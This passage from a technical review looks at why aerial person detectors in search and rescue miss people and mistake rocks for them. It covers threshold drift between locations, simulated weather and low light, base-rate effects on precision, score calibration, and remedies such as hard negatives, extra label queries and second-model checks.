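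### Thresholds that fail at the next location

For the HERIDAL test, Venkat and Anjali set the threshold as a search team would have to, by fitting it to their false-alarm limit at one location and using it unchanged at the test locations. They ran the whole procedure twice, with different versions of the software on different machines.

| Limit on false alarms per image | Earlier run: recall | Earlier run: actual false alarms per image | Later run: recall | Later run: actual false alarms per image |
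|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52.6% | 1.70 | 45.1% | 0.87 |
| 1.0 | 59.0% | 3.08 | 53.1% | 1.68 |

The detector produced 1.7 times the limit of 0.5 false alarms per image in the later run and 3.1 to 3.4 times the limit in the earlier one. In a survey of 5,000 photographs, a team that had planned to check 2,500 false alarms would have had to check 4,350 at the later run's rate, or 8,500 at the earlier run's highest rate. When Venkat and Anjali used the later run's test results to choose a higher threshold that gave exactly 0.5 false alarms per image, recall was only 36.9%.

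The direction of the drift is clearer than its size. Two runs of the same recipe differed by a factor of about two, and the 95% confidence interval for the 45.1% recall is 38% to 61%. One location contains 1,312 of the 3,091 people, so it strongly affects the overall figures. Venkat and Anjali set each threshold using a single location. Using several kinds of terrain might have made the thresholds more reliable, but they did not test this. A second model that re-scored the detector's finds (discussed later among the remedies) raised recall but did not reliably reduce false alarms.

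### A person who keeps still

Venkat and Anjali also filmed one person holding still in several poses, from heights of 30 to 117 m, and again counted only each detector's top 16 detections per frame. This test is easier than most searches, since few teams could check 16 detections in every frame.

The person in ordinary earth-toned clothes lay in the open at 117 m, sat by a tree at 90 m and was half hidden under branches at 60 m. The best version of YOLO11n ranked the person in its top 16 in 0% to 7.5% of samples, and Venkat and Anjali's own detector did so in at most 1%. When the person wore a bright vest, YOLO11n's rate rose to as much as 100% at 90 m and 95% at 60 m. At 117 m, neither detector exceeded 33% even with the vest.

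The vest's effect suggests that clothing matters a lot, and the poor result at 117 m suggests that size does too. But height, pose and cover changed together from clip to clip, so Venkat and Anjali decline to say which was responsible. The groups contained between 5 and 83 samples, and neighbouring frames showed almost the same scene. All the field footage showed one or two people at one site on two afternoons, so they make no claim about the chance of finding someone in a real search. Their company paid for the work, so their report that a standard detector beat their own is more credible.

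### Nine simulated conditions

Search teams often fly in smoke, rain or failing light, but few public test images show these conditions. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) simulated nine such conditions, each at three strengths, on test photographs from HERIDAL and SARD. They ran three detectors on the altered images: Faster R-CNN, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR, which is based on the transformer, a newer type of network. They chose each detector's threshold on clear images and kept it fixed. The table gives the range of recall across the three detectors at the strongest setting.

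| Condition | HERIDAL | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 75–79% | 88–89% |
| Sun glare on water | 61–68% | 63–67% |
| Standing flood water | 33–47% | 46–50% |
| Muddy water | 2–16% | 7–19% |
| Smoke | 15–41% | 30–39% |
| Firelit haze | 9–40% | 10–41% |
| Dust | 7–10% | 5–16% |
| Rain | 0.3–6% | 78–86% |
| Motion blur | 0–0.3% | 33–48% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

All these losses rest on simulation, and only the underlying photographs are real. The haze model shows how the simulation works. It replaces each pixel's colour J with

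I = Jt + A(1 − t)

where A is the colour of the haze and t the share of light from the ground that gets through. If two neighbouring points differ in colour, this formula multiplies the difference by t. In the thickest smoke t averages 0.25, so a person's contrast with the ground falls to a quarter.

Contrast does not explain everything. The thickest dust had nearly the same t as the thickest smoke, yet YOLOv11 found 39% of people in the smoky SARD images and only 6% in the dusty ones. The simulated dust is also brown, grainy and patchier than the smoke, but Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not test these features separately.

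Simulated rain did little harm to detection on SARD but severe harm on HERIDAL. The software scales streaks to the width of the image, so the longest were about 120 pixels on a HERIDAL photograph and 19 on a SARD frame. Most people in both sets fit in boxes with sides of 32 to 96 pixels, so a streak on HERIDAL could be longer than a person. The motion-blur results differ between the two sets for the same reason. Real rain could have some of this effect, because a drop near the lens covers the same share of the picture at any height, while a person looks smaller as the drone climbs. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not repeat the test with streaks scaled to the people, so their results don't show how much harm real rain would do.

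Most of the conditions mainly caused misses, but glare also caused many false alarms. On SARD, the strongest glare raised Faster R-CNN's false positives from 33 to 655 and cut its precision from 97% to 51%.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani's YOLOv11 found 77% of people in clear HERIDAL images, with about 0.4 false alarms per image, while Venkat and Anjali's YOLO11n found 45% at new locations, with 0.87. New terrain doesn't explain the whole gap, because Vinaykumar and Kamasani used a larger version of the detector on full-resolution tiles, whereas Venkat and Anjali shrank whole photographs to 800 pixels, which reduces HERIDAL's average box from 64 pixels a side to about 13. Vinaykumar and Kamasani also used HERIDAL's official test images unchanged, so their 77% is too high if their release contained the same copies.

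### Low light

The strongest low-light setting leaves 4.5% of the original light and adds the noise that cameras produce in dim conditions. Vinaykumar and Kamasani compare it to dusk rather than full darkness. None of the three detectors found anyone at this setting in either set. A lower threshold would not have helped, because average precision was at most 1%. Vinaykumar and Kamasani also trained YOLOv11 on SARD twice more from different random starting points and got zero each time.

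The detectors differed widely when the darkening was less severe. With a third of the light left, Faster R-CNN still found 45% of the people in HERIDAL, while YOLOv11 found 5% and RT-DETR found none. The people were evidently still recognisable at that level, so much of the loss came from the detectors rather than from a lack of information in the images.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani made one check on real night photographs. They selected the 300 darkest images from a test set of VisDrone, the public drone collection, and ran the YOLOv11 they had trained on SARD. It found 2 of 759 people. This is consistent with the simulation, but the images show lit city streets, while SARD shows staged rescues in the countryside, so the detector might have done badly on those streets in daylight too. Running the detector on daytime photographs of similar streets would have shown how much of the failure was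 due to darkness, and they list this as the first check to add.

They also retrained each SARD detector with a darkened copy of every training image, using only the two milder settings, and then tested it on the strongest.

| Detector | Recall at the strongest low-light setting, before and after | Average change in recall in the other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0% → 12.1% | +3.7 points |
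| RT-DETR | 0% → 5.9% | −4.3 points |
| YOLOv11 | 0% → 18.8% | −1.9 points |

The detectors improved at a level of darkness they had never trained on, so the original training images were part of the problem. But the gain was too small for a night search, and RT-DETR got worse in most of the other conditions. On the real night photographs, the retrained YOLOv11 found 4 of the 759 people instead of 2. Training on artificially darkened images therefore did little to prepare it for real night images, at least in cities.

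Since the operator cannot see such misses on the screen, Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest that the drone measure the ambient light and warn the operator when there is too little for the detector. The warning would stop a team from treating a useless flight as a completed search, though it would not help the detector find anyone.

### The same mountain in autumn

Dumenčić and colleagues trained their detector on photographs from July 2024 and tested it on real images from a second outing. On 27 October they returned to Učka with 78 volunteers and sent them on a treasure hunt for 150 markers so that people would spread out over the slopes. Drones flew three search missions on autopilot. The table compares the detector's recall on these images with its July results at the same ground sample distances.

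| Ground per pixel | July | Mission 1 | Mission 2 | Mission 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–1.5 cm | 98% | 100% | – | 100% |
| 1.5–2.0 cm | 96% | 71% | 51% | 67% |
| 2.0–2.5 cm | 95% | 68% | 37% | 38% |
| 2.5–3.0 cm | 90% | 80% | – | – |
| 3.0–3.5 cm | 88% | 37% | – | – |

Recall fell sharply in most groups even though the mountain was the same. Dumenčić and colleagues point out that the July volunteers had mostly kept together on one path, so the training images showed few kinds of background. But in October, fog and wind also blurred the photographs from missions 2 and 3, and one camera in mission 1 took such poor pictures that even people had trouble finding anyone in them. The figures do not separate these causes. Some are also based on very few people, since mission 3 produced only seven labelled examples.

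The drop matters because the autopilot used the July recall to estimate how thoroughly it had searched each area. If the estimate is based on 95% recall when the detector actually finds 68% of people, the drone will move on too soon.

Dumenčić and colleagues conclude that the predicted and actual progress of the search agreed well, but they could compare the two for only one of the five flights. On the other four, they had too few people or could not tell the people apart. They scored only photographs that contained people and give no count of false alarms, so the trial does not measure how often the detector marked Učka's limestone as a person.

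### Changing one thing at a time

On Učka, as in Venkat and Anjali's footage, too many things changed at once to identify the cause of a miss. In an earlier study, *NOMAD*, Russell Bernal, Scheirer and Cleland-Huang (2023) came closest to a controlled test of distance with real people. They filmed 100 actors who each walked, lay down and hid behind an obstacle, repeating the routine with the drone at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 m. The drone was always as far away horizontally as it was high, so the camera looked down at about the same angle each time. Annotators recorded how much of the body was visible in every frame.

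In *Psych-Occlusion*, Russell Bernal, Cleland-Huang and Scheirer (2024) trained a detector on 80 of the actors and tested it on 10 others. They judged its performance too poor whenever less than half the body was visible and the drone was more than 10 m away. People who searched the same kind of images also did worse as distance and cover increased. The researchers divided the actors at random, and there were only 12 filming sites, so the test images probably showed ground that also appeared in the training images. The results would presumably have been worse on new terrain.

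More recent tests of height are less direct. *TDBench* (2025) placed simulated cameras from 5 to 150 m above identical scenes, which isolates height better than any real flight. Accuracy generally fell as height increased, but the test used computer graphics and general models that answer questions about pictures. In *WildBox* (2026), which used drone video of savanna animals, detectors found slightly more of the animals on higher flights, and the camera's tilt made little difference. But the pilots could zoom in up to four times, so a higher drone did not necessarily record fewer pixels per animal.

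A July 2026 flight test in India, *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning*, covers detecting people but gives only impressions of performance. It reports that the system performed best at 25 m, but also that detection was more stable at 16 m than higher up.

*UAV-OVO* (2026) held back certain viewing angles from training and found a clear drop in performance on them. The task was to recognise what people were doing in a video rather than to find them, so the size of the drop does not apply to search detectors.

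Only one of these tests changed nothing but the background, and it used seals. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025), researchers pasted 44 seals that a detector had already found into 15 new scenes each. The detector missed 42 of the 660 pasted seals, or 6.4%. It missed 8 of 44 on rocky backgrounds and 14 of 44 on beaches, but almost none in deserts, cities or offices. Rocky ground can therefore make a detector miss an animal it would otherwise find. This effect is untested with people, and the pasting itself may have caused some of the misses.

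Image generators could make such experiments easier. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) created 5,453 artificial aerial images with chosen landscapes, seasons and weather. Vehicle detectors did worst in urban and industrial scenes and had similar weaknesses on real images. The same method could produce images of one hillside with and without boulders, and with and without a person.

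### How many false alarms are rocks?

Almost none of these tests show how often detectors mistook rocks for people, because researchers usually count false alarms without recording what the detector marked. Venkat and Anjali report false alarms per image, and Vinaykumar and Kamasani report totals. In the thermal studies described earlier, neither Broyles and colleagues nor Burke and colleagues counted rocks separately. Doull and colleagues came closest, but they sorted false detections by how rocky the ground was rather than by what the detector had marked.

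*Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) sorts some false alarms by object. It tests detectors that take a written description of what to look for, and it includes images with no people in them. For three of the detectors, between 63% and 79% of the false "person" reports overlapped with belongings, finds that might still help a search team. Without further training, a fourth detector, GLIP, reported about 21 false people per image, only about 6% of which overlapped with belongings. Several of the detectors made far fewer false "person" reports when the researchers added belongings to the list of things to find. This suggests that some false alarms occur because the detector has no better label available, which may also be true of false alarms on rocks.

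Venkat and Anjali's later test produced 0.87 false alarms per image, or roughly 1,400 false boxes over 1,582 photographs. Someone could count how many of these were rocks in about two hours if they took five seconds to label each box as a rock, stump, bush, shadow or dropped item.

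## Why rocks pass for people and why most alarms are false

False alarms on rocks have two good explanations. A network trained on few images of boulders may respond to features that boulders share with people. People are also so rare in search images that even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

### What training leaves open

Training rewards a network for separating people from the background in its training images, whichever features it uses. If every body-sized patch with a sharp edge and a shadow in those images were a person, a network could score perfectly by reporting all such patches, without learning about heads or limbs. It would then report boulders on a hillside as people. Medlock and colleagues offer this kind of explanation for the Giant's Causeway, but it is untested.

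The best test of whether gaps in training images cause false alarms is in a 2025 paper by Wu, He and colleagues. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* describes running a detector trained on driving images on pictures of horses with no people in them. The detector reported more than 1,000 pedestrians. After further training with 100 horse pictures in which it had to treat everything as background, the false pedestrians fell to about 300. Since the network's design had not changed, gaps in the original training images must have caused much of the error. In a broader version of the experiment, accuracy on driving images fell by only about one percentage point, which suggests that the detector had not simply become more reluctant to report anything. Repeating the experiment with boulders would need little more than 100 photographs of empty scree.

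Wu and colleagues also mapped which parts of each picture activated the network most. For correct detections, the maps highlighted the object itself. For false ones, they highlighted edges, corners or background, such as the greenery around the spot where the network wrongly detected a bird. Wu and colleagues suggest that either an object's features or its usual surroundings are enough to trigger a detection. The maps are weaker evidence than the horse experiment, because they are selected examples and strong activation in a region does not prove that the region caused the detection.

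### Texture, shape and small bodies

For several years, the usual account was that networks recognize objects by their texture. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues blended the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Networks tended to identify the object by its texture, while people identified it by its shape.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that texture was the stronger signal in those pictures because it covered the background as well as the object. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. When they smoothed away texture, an older standard network kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, it kept only 28%, while human volunteers kept 76%. A coarser three-by-three shuffle, which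 spoils the overall outline but leaves larger parts intact, reduced accuracy much less. The network evidently relied on local shape, meaning short edges and parts of outlines.

This makes confusion with rocks easy to understand, because a body 20 pixels across shows little more than a few short edges, and a boulder has similar ones. Several newer networks lost much less accuracy in the shuffling test, and the best of them nearly matched the volunteers. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) likewise reports that several recent networks still carried the information needed to separate objects from background after the researchers randomised the textures. But greater sensitivity to shape helps only if the image shows the shape, which a view from directly overhead often does not.

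The image features a network relies on also depend on its task. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture and colour than networks trained on everyday photographs. But the aerial and satellite networks classified types of land, such as fields and housing, which differ mainly in texture, so the finding may not apply to person detectors.

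### Unfamiliar ground and missed people

Biologists' camera traps, which photograph passing animals from a fixed spot, provided an early measurement of how much the background matters. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained networks on images from 10 locations and tested them both there and at nine others. The error rate in naming the animal rose from 19% at familiar locations to 41% at new ones. Average precision for detectors fell less, from about 77% to 71%. Using four times as many images from each training location raised naming accuracy on cropped animals at new locations only from 80.6% to 83.4%, so more photographs of the same places are a poor substitute for photographs of new ones. According to *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), such models still "tend to learn the cameras as much as the animals".

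These scores combine misses with other errors. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) counted misses and false positives separately after moving single objects from everyday photographs onto other natural backgrounds. Across five detectors, some of them recent, misses rose by 90% to 227%, while false positives fell by 33% to 61%. The detectors seem not to have proposed most of the missed objects as candidates, even with low scores, so a lower threshold would recover few of them. On new terrain, a search team that lowers its threshold may therefore get more false alarms without finding many more people.

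The experiment can't show what happens on rocky ground, so the fall in false positives doesn't rule out the idea that unfamiliar ground makes detectors mark rocks. Zlotnikov and colleagues chose backgrounds with no detectable objects in them, which may have excluded any scene with a boulder that looked like a person. The original photographs also contained other objects that a detector could misidentify. The experiment still suggests that an unfamiliar background is not enough to cause a false alarm unless something in it resembles the target.

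Moving an object to a new background can hide it from the network, which wouldn't happen if either the object or its usual surroundings were enough for recognition. The network probably combines evidence from both. That would explain both errors in the search for Patricia Wu-Murad. The software may have missed searchers because they were in unfamiliar surroundings, and mistaken some rocks for people because their edges and shadows were strong enough evidence on their own. Nobody has tested this explanation on the images from Japan.

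Zlotnikov and colleagues also found that, even on the original backgrounds, rotating an object raised misses by 94% on average, and shrinking it raised them by 106%. A person lying on the ground appears both rotated and smaller in images taken by a drone high above.

### Why the scores stay high

One might expect a network to give an unfamiliar object a low score, but nothing in its design ensures this. A typical detector adds up the evidence for a person into a number s and converts it into a score:

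score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The score is 50% when s is 0 and 95% when s is 3. It depends on how strongly a patch shows the features associated with people in training, not on whether the training images included anything like the patch. A boulder with a hard edge and a deep shadow can get a high s because training included no images that would have lowered it. In one test, Wu and colleagues ran a detector on images that contained none of the objects it had learned, and its false detections had an average score of 46%.

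Yu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection*, reduced such overconfidence by averaging the outputs of several parallel branches of a network. This suggests that some of the high scores arise by chance in a single branch. Because the branches learned from the same examples, they should mostly agree on familiar objects but agree less often on anything else.

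A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the finds it scores at 80% are correct. Older image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture, were too confident, and became more so as the pictures grew less familiar. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that newer classifiers are too cautious on familiar pictures, and that their calibration often improves on unfamiliar ones. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that a classifier is overconfident.

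The evidence on detectors is less encouraging. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that detectors are poorly calibrated on familiar and unfamiliar images alike. It also reports that most of a detector's candidates score near zero, which makes an average calibration error hard to interpret. A low average could hide large errors among the few high-scoring detections that an operator sees. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in new settings, finds that scores in those settings can be too high or too low, and that the error can vary with object size.

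The same score can also mean different things in different detectors. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* compares four detectors on 4,400 forest images without people, all at a threshold of 25%. GLIP falsely detected a person in every image, OmDet-Turbo in 43% of them, GroundingDINO in 27% and OWLv2 in none. OWLv2 may have avoided false alarms only because its scores run low, in which case it would also miss people at that threshold. Scores from detectors of this kind also depend on the wording of the written prompt. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), which tested them on crops, notes that one object may score 0.78 under one prompt and 0.15 under another.

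### One person in a million places

The second explanation would hold even for a network that had learned the right features. Let p be the base rate, the share of examined places that contain a person. Let r be the recall, and let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of empty places that the detector reports as people. Among N places, the detector correctly reports rpN people and wrongly reports f(1 − p)N empty places. Precision is the correct reports divided by all reports, and N cancels out:

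precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Suppose one place in a million contains a person and the detector has a recall of 90%.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms in a million places | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 47% |

The detector in the first row correctly classifies 99.9% of empty places, but more than 99.9% of its alarms are false. Perfect recall would raise its precision only to 0.1%.

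One of the small networks that Venkat and Anjali tested on thermal images scores about 20,000 positions per frame, so it checks a million in 50 frames. It raised only 0.17 false alarms per frame, or one for every 118,000 positions, but it also found only 5.7% of the people. If one position in a million contained a person, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. False alarms per image are easier to compare than false alarms per place, because a "place" has no natural size.

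### The same detector in a test and in a search

Venkat and Anjali's best system for mountain photographs used a second model to re-score the first model's detections. At new locations, it found 53.7% of the people and made 0.64 false detections per image. The photographs contained almost two people each on average, so about 62% of its detections were correct.

The search for Patricia Wu-Murad produced 18,759 images, which would yield about 12,000 false detections at the same rate. If she were visible in three of the images, the software would be expected to mark her in one or two, and about one detection in 7,500 would be correct. Even if she were visible in 20, precision would fall from 62% to below 0.1%, although the detector would be no worse. These figures leave out the searchers who also appear in the footage.

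The figure of 12,000 illustrates the arithmetic and does not estimate what happened in Japan. Manzini and Murphy used a different detector, and the later version flagged 1,377 images, so a total of 12,000 would require an average of nearly nine boxes per flagged image. Much of the footage was also video, so there would be fewer separate objects than detections.

Successful searches are a better test of the explanation, because most alarms should be false there too if it is right. This was true of the Polish search, where only one of the 81 hits was the missing man.

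The rarity of people explains why a detector with a low false-alarm rate can still send a search team mostly to rocks. It does not explain misses, or Doull and colleagues' finding that a larger share of detections was false on rockier ground. People were not rare at the Giant's Causeway, so the overcount there suggests a high false-alarm rate, which learned cues explain better than rarity does.

The way researchers choose training images can also make the scores misleading. When a training photograph contained people, half the time Manzini and Murphy's procedure deliberately cut out a piece that included a person. In the search, nearly every piece of every image had no one in it. Suppose a simpler program gives each piece one score. If half its training pieces contained a person and a score of 60% was accurate for the training set, that score meant odds of 1.5 to 1 that a piece contained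 a person. If, in the field, only one piece in 10,000 contains a person, the odds for the same score shrink by a factor of about 10,000, and the true probability is 0.015%.

A real detector examines many boxes in each piece, and most of them are empty even in training, so the correction would be different. But a detector trained on images where people are common will generally give scores that are too high where people are rare. The Australian fire service's 35% was probably too high for this reason, unless the software's maker had already corrected for it.

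### When an alarm is worth acting on

A low precision does not make a detector useless. What matters is how the cost of acting on a false alarm compares with the cost of ignoring a real person. Call these costs C_FP and C_FN, and let q be the probability that a find is a person. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − q)C_FP, and ignoring the find has an expected cost of qC_FN. Acting is therefore the better choice when

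q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, a team should check any find that has more than a 1 in 1,001 chance (about 0.1%) of being a person.

The ratio depends on what "acting" involves. Suppose a rescue service would work 10,000 hours to save one life. A ground visit that takes ten hours of work gives the ratio of 1,000 to 1. Looking at a box on a screen for five seconds gives a ratio of about seven million to one, and a cut-off near 0.00001%. In the example above, about one detection in 7,500 was correct, so an average detection has a 0.013% probability of being a person. That justifies a look, but it justifies a visit only if the look makes a person seem more likely. Looking at all 12,000 detections would take about 17 hours. The formula treats each check as separate, but reviewers get tired, so each false alarm does more harm as the number of alarms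 rises.

The cut-off rises when acting could harm someone. If detaining or attacking the wrong person is 100 times worse than letting the right one go, the cut-off is 100/101, or about 99%. Here q must be the probability that this is the person sought. A person detector cannot estimate that because it only separates people from background. The standard is also very hard to meet because such people are rare. With one in a million places and a recall of 90%, a precision of 99% allows at most one false alarm in 110 million places.

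It would also be hard to show that a system met this standard. A test would need about 300 finds, all of them correct, to establish with 95% confidence that the precision was at least 99%, and the result would apply only to conditions like those in the test. Correcting the scores beforehand may not help, because Hekler and colleagues found that standard corrections worked well on familiar images but could leave newer classifiers worse calibrated than before on very unfamiliar ones.

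Before a blast, a quarry crew must make sure that nobody is nearby. For decisions like this, the dangerous error is missing a person, and the crew needs the probability that the area is empty. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that detectors don't provide this probability, because a region without a box has no score. When the researchers used the ordinary scores as a substitute, the calibration error was 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. They could correct it for regions of one size, but the correction failed on other sizes. So when a detector finds nobody, its scores can't be used to work out how likely the area is to be empty.

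### Acts the law forbids

The cost formula does not apply to an act that the law prohibits, such as deliberately attacking a civilian. Costs can guide only a choice among lawful acts. Giving the prohibited act a very high cost does not rule it out. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the formula still allows one wrongful act in every 100 at the cut-off, and anyone who claims a large enough benefit from acting can lower the cut-off further. An infinite cost would raise the cut-off to 100%, which no detector can reach. People may still have to judge, under uncertainty, whether a prohibition covers a particular case. A calibrated probability could inform that judgement, but a cost ratio cannot settle it.

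## Tests of remedies: training data, sensors, second models and human reviewers

Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but makes the software miss more people. A remedy has to reduce one error without increasing the other. Researchers have tried changing the training images, the labels, the sensors and the checks that follow detection. Few measured both errors, and almost none counted errors involving rocks.

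### Training on empty ground

The most direct remedy for false alarms on rocks is to train the detector on pictures of rocks labelled as background. Engineers find the most useful examples, called hard negatives, by running a trained detector over images without people and collecting the boxes it wrongly draws. They then train it again with those patches labelled as background. Wu and colleagues' experiment with horse pictures shows that training on background can work.

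In the closest aerial test, *Detecting Mammals in UAV Images* (2018), Kellenberger, Marcos and Tuia trained a network to find large mammals in 654 drone photographs of a Namibian reserve, where rocks, tree trunks and mounds of earth are easy to confuse with animals from above. Earlier detectors, tested on realistic amounts of empty savanna, had produced at least 20 false alarms for every animal at 80% recall. The new training method, which included hard background examples, produced about a tenth as many false alarms as the previous best system. At 90% recall, rangers would have to check only a third as much imagery.

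That gain came from the whole recipe, so how much the hard negatives contributed is unknown. The test photographs came from the same reserve and four days as the training photographs. Kellenberger and colleagues split the photographs individually into training and test sets, although neighbouring ones overlapped, so some test photographs may have shown rocks that the network had learned to ignore during training. The gain would probably be smaller in another reserve.

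Training a detector on the search area itself is not enough. The detector that Dumenčić and colleagues trained on Učka missed far more people when the team returned to the same mountain in autumn. Retraining on darkened images, as Vinaykumar and Kamasani did for AegisBench, brought only small gains at the darkest setting.

Using images of the search area as examples of empty ground is also risky, because the missing person may be in one of them. Training would then teach the detector to ignore that person. A team could instead photograph a similar slope nearby after checking that nobody is on it. Venkat and Anjali plan to test whether images known to be empty can help calibrate a detector for a new site.

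Some false alarms on stones may be preventable without new training. *Drones4Good* (2023) shows a detector marking small stones as people in a very sharp image, and attributes the error to the stones' resemblance to people in coarser images. A stone 20 cm across fills 20 pixels at 1 cm per pixel, the same as a body 50 cm across at 2.5 cm per pixel. Given the drone's height above the ground, software could shrink the image to the scale of the training images, or reject boxes too small to hold a person. Neither step would help with a boulder as big as a person, and the second could discard someone who is mostly hidden.

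### Giving the detector other names to choose from

A detector given only the label "person" has no better label for a lost jacket. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* tests whether more labels help. The researchers ran the four language-guided detectors described earlier on the same 4,400 forest images without people, first asking for "person" alone, then for "person" along with clothes, hat, shoes, gloves and bag. They tested both the published detectors and versions retrained on forest images of people and belongings. The table shows the number of false "person" reports at a threshold of 25%, averaged over three training runs for the retrained versions.

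| Detector | Published, "person" only | Published, full list | Retrained, "person" only | Retrained, full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundingDINO | 3,977 | 1,467 | 5,172 | 301 |
| GLIP | 89,942 | 91,457 | 27,913 | 3,172 |
| OmDet-Turbo | 3,686 | 2,642 | 3,790 | 1,375 |
| OWLv2 | 0 | 0 | 216 | 216 |

After retraining, the full list of names cut false reports by factors of about 17, 9 and 3 for the first three detectors. OWLv2 scores each name separately, so the other names made no difference to it. At the same threshold, the retrained detectors with the extra names missed at most about 1% of the people they had found with "person" alone, and the first three also found some people they had previously missed.

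The factor of 17 overstates the effect of the extra names alone. The researchers always retrained with the full list, so "person" alone was an unfamiliar query afterwards, and GroundingDINO made more false reports with that query than before retraining. In the published versions, the full list cut false reports by a factor of 2.7 for GroundingDINO and 1.4 for OmDet-Turbo, and did not help GLIP. Compared with the published versions queried with "person" alone, the full list and retraining together cut false reports by a factor of 13 for GroundingDINO, 28 for GLIP and 2.7 for OmDet-Turbo.

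"Rock" was not among the names, and 4,220 of the 4,400 images showed belongings, so this is only indirect evidence about boulders. Any rocks reported by mistake would be among the false reports that overlapped no labelled object. After retraining, the full list cut these from 822 to 71 for GroundingDINO, from 13,473 to 1,381 for GLIP and from 686 to 241 for OmDet-Turbo. The detectors may have relabelled some of this clutter as bags or shoes, or the longer query may have changed their scores more generally. The researchers do not claim to have established the cause. A search team would still have to check any relabelled clutter, because reported belongings count as clues.

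Adding "rock" to the detector's list of labels would be an easy experiment, and a team could safely ignore most of the finds labelled as rocks. But the detector might label a curled-up person in grey clothes as a rock. After retraining, it mislabelled no more than about 0.2% of people as belongings, but a crouching person looks more like a rock than like a glove. The images also came from a handheld camera near the forest floor, where objects appear much larger than they do from a high-flying drone.

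Word choice can matter as much as the length of the list. When the researchers replaced "person" with "hiker", the retrained GLIP's average precision on people fell from 68% to 21%. A searcher might easily type "hiker", so a team should settle on the wording in advance and test it.

### A second model on the ground

A small drone can carry only a small computer, but it can send promising parts of each image to a larger model on the ground. Venkat and Anjali tested this on photographs from their 15 held-out HERIDAL locations. YOLO11n picked its 16 highest-scoring points in each photograph, and a second network re-scored a small crop around each one. The second network had trained on YOLO11n's top detections in the training images, labelled as hits or mistakes, so its negative examples included clutter that YOLO11n had mistaken for people.

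With false alarms limited to 0.5 per image, the second network raised recall from 44.9% to 53.7%, a gain of 8.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 12.5). The network can only re-score YOLO11n's existing detections, but it separated people from clutter better, so more of the correct but low-confidence detections could be accepted without exceeding the limit.

False detections did not clearly fall. The average dropped from 0.86 to 0.64 per image, but the confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.75 to a rise of 0.30, and the number fell at only 6 of the 15 locations. The recall gain is also less certain than its interval suggests, because one location accounted for about half of it. Venkat and Anjali also chose this analysis after the run, and they have not repeated the run. They did rule out that any extra network would have helped, since a network trained for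 just as long on the same crops, but with shuffled labels, found only 6.6% of the people.

A second network placed after their own small detector had almost the opposite effect. False detections fell from 1.92 to 0.80 per image, while recall barely changed, from 47.5% to 46.7%. The benefit of a second model evidently depends on the first model's errors and on the thresholds. A second model also cannot find people outside the crops it receives. YOLO11n's full set of detections included 81% of the people, but the 16 crops included only 71%, so no second model could have raised recall above 71% in this arrangement.

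Requiring two models to agree prevents fewer false alarms than their separate error rates suggest. Suppose each marks one boulder in 100 as a person. If their errors were independent, both would mark the same boulder only once in 10,000. But the first model marks the boulders that look most like people, so the second will probably mark far more than one in 100 of those. A second check should therefore help most when it uses different evidence, such as an image from another angle, another sensor or a later moment.

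General vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, are a natural choice for a second check because they have learned from far more varied pictures than a search detector has. They could also search a wider area around each detection for similar rocks. But no 2026 test appears to measure both how many false alarms such a checker removes from aerial search images and how many people it wrongly rejects. The closest evidence is *TDBench*, the 2025 test with simulated cameras, in which such models generally became less accurate as height increased. Current models may do much better, but they cannot recover detail that the camera did not record.

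The data for a proper test already exist. At new locations, YOLO11n made roughly 1,400 correct detections and 1,400 false ones. Researchers could give a vision-language model the image crops from all 2,800, with and without their surroundings, and count how many false detections it accepts and how many correct ones it rejects. They would also need to test it with a realistic proportion of false detections, because a model that wrongly accepts 5% of boulders would still pass 600 of the 12,000 false detections in the earlier example based on the Japanese search.

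### Looking for movement

Movement is another kind of evidence. *Moving Like a Human* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2026) describes software that uses it to help drones follow a chosen person, who may be only 10 to 60 pixels tall. The software tracks up to 120 corner points between two frames to work out how the camera moved. It then shifts the earlier frame to match the later one and subtracts the two. Rocks and bare ground should cancel out, leaving only things that moved on their own. A small network looks for people in the result. Every eighth frame, another network examines the last 16 frames and rejects anything that has not moved like a human.

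On 4,200 frames without people, the first network made 0.34 false detections per frame, and the motion check cut this to 0.165. The check does not always remove rocks, because small errors in aligning the frames leave traces along sharp edges, and a sunlit boulder has many of these. When the software had to choose its own target, it still locked on to a false one about once every five seconds. In normal use an operator chooses the target, which avoids this problem.

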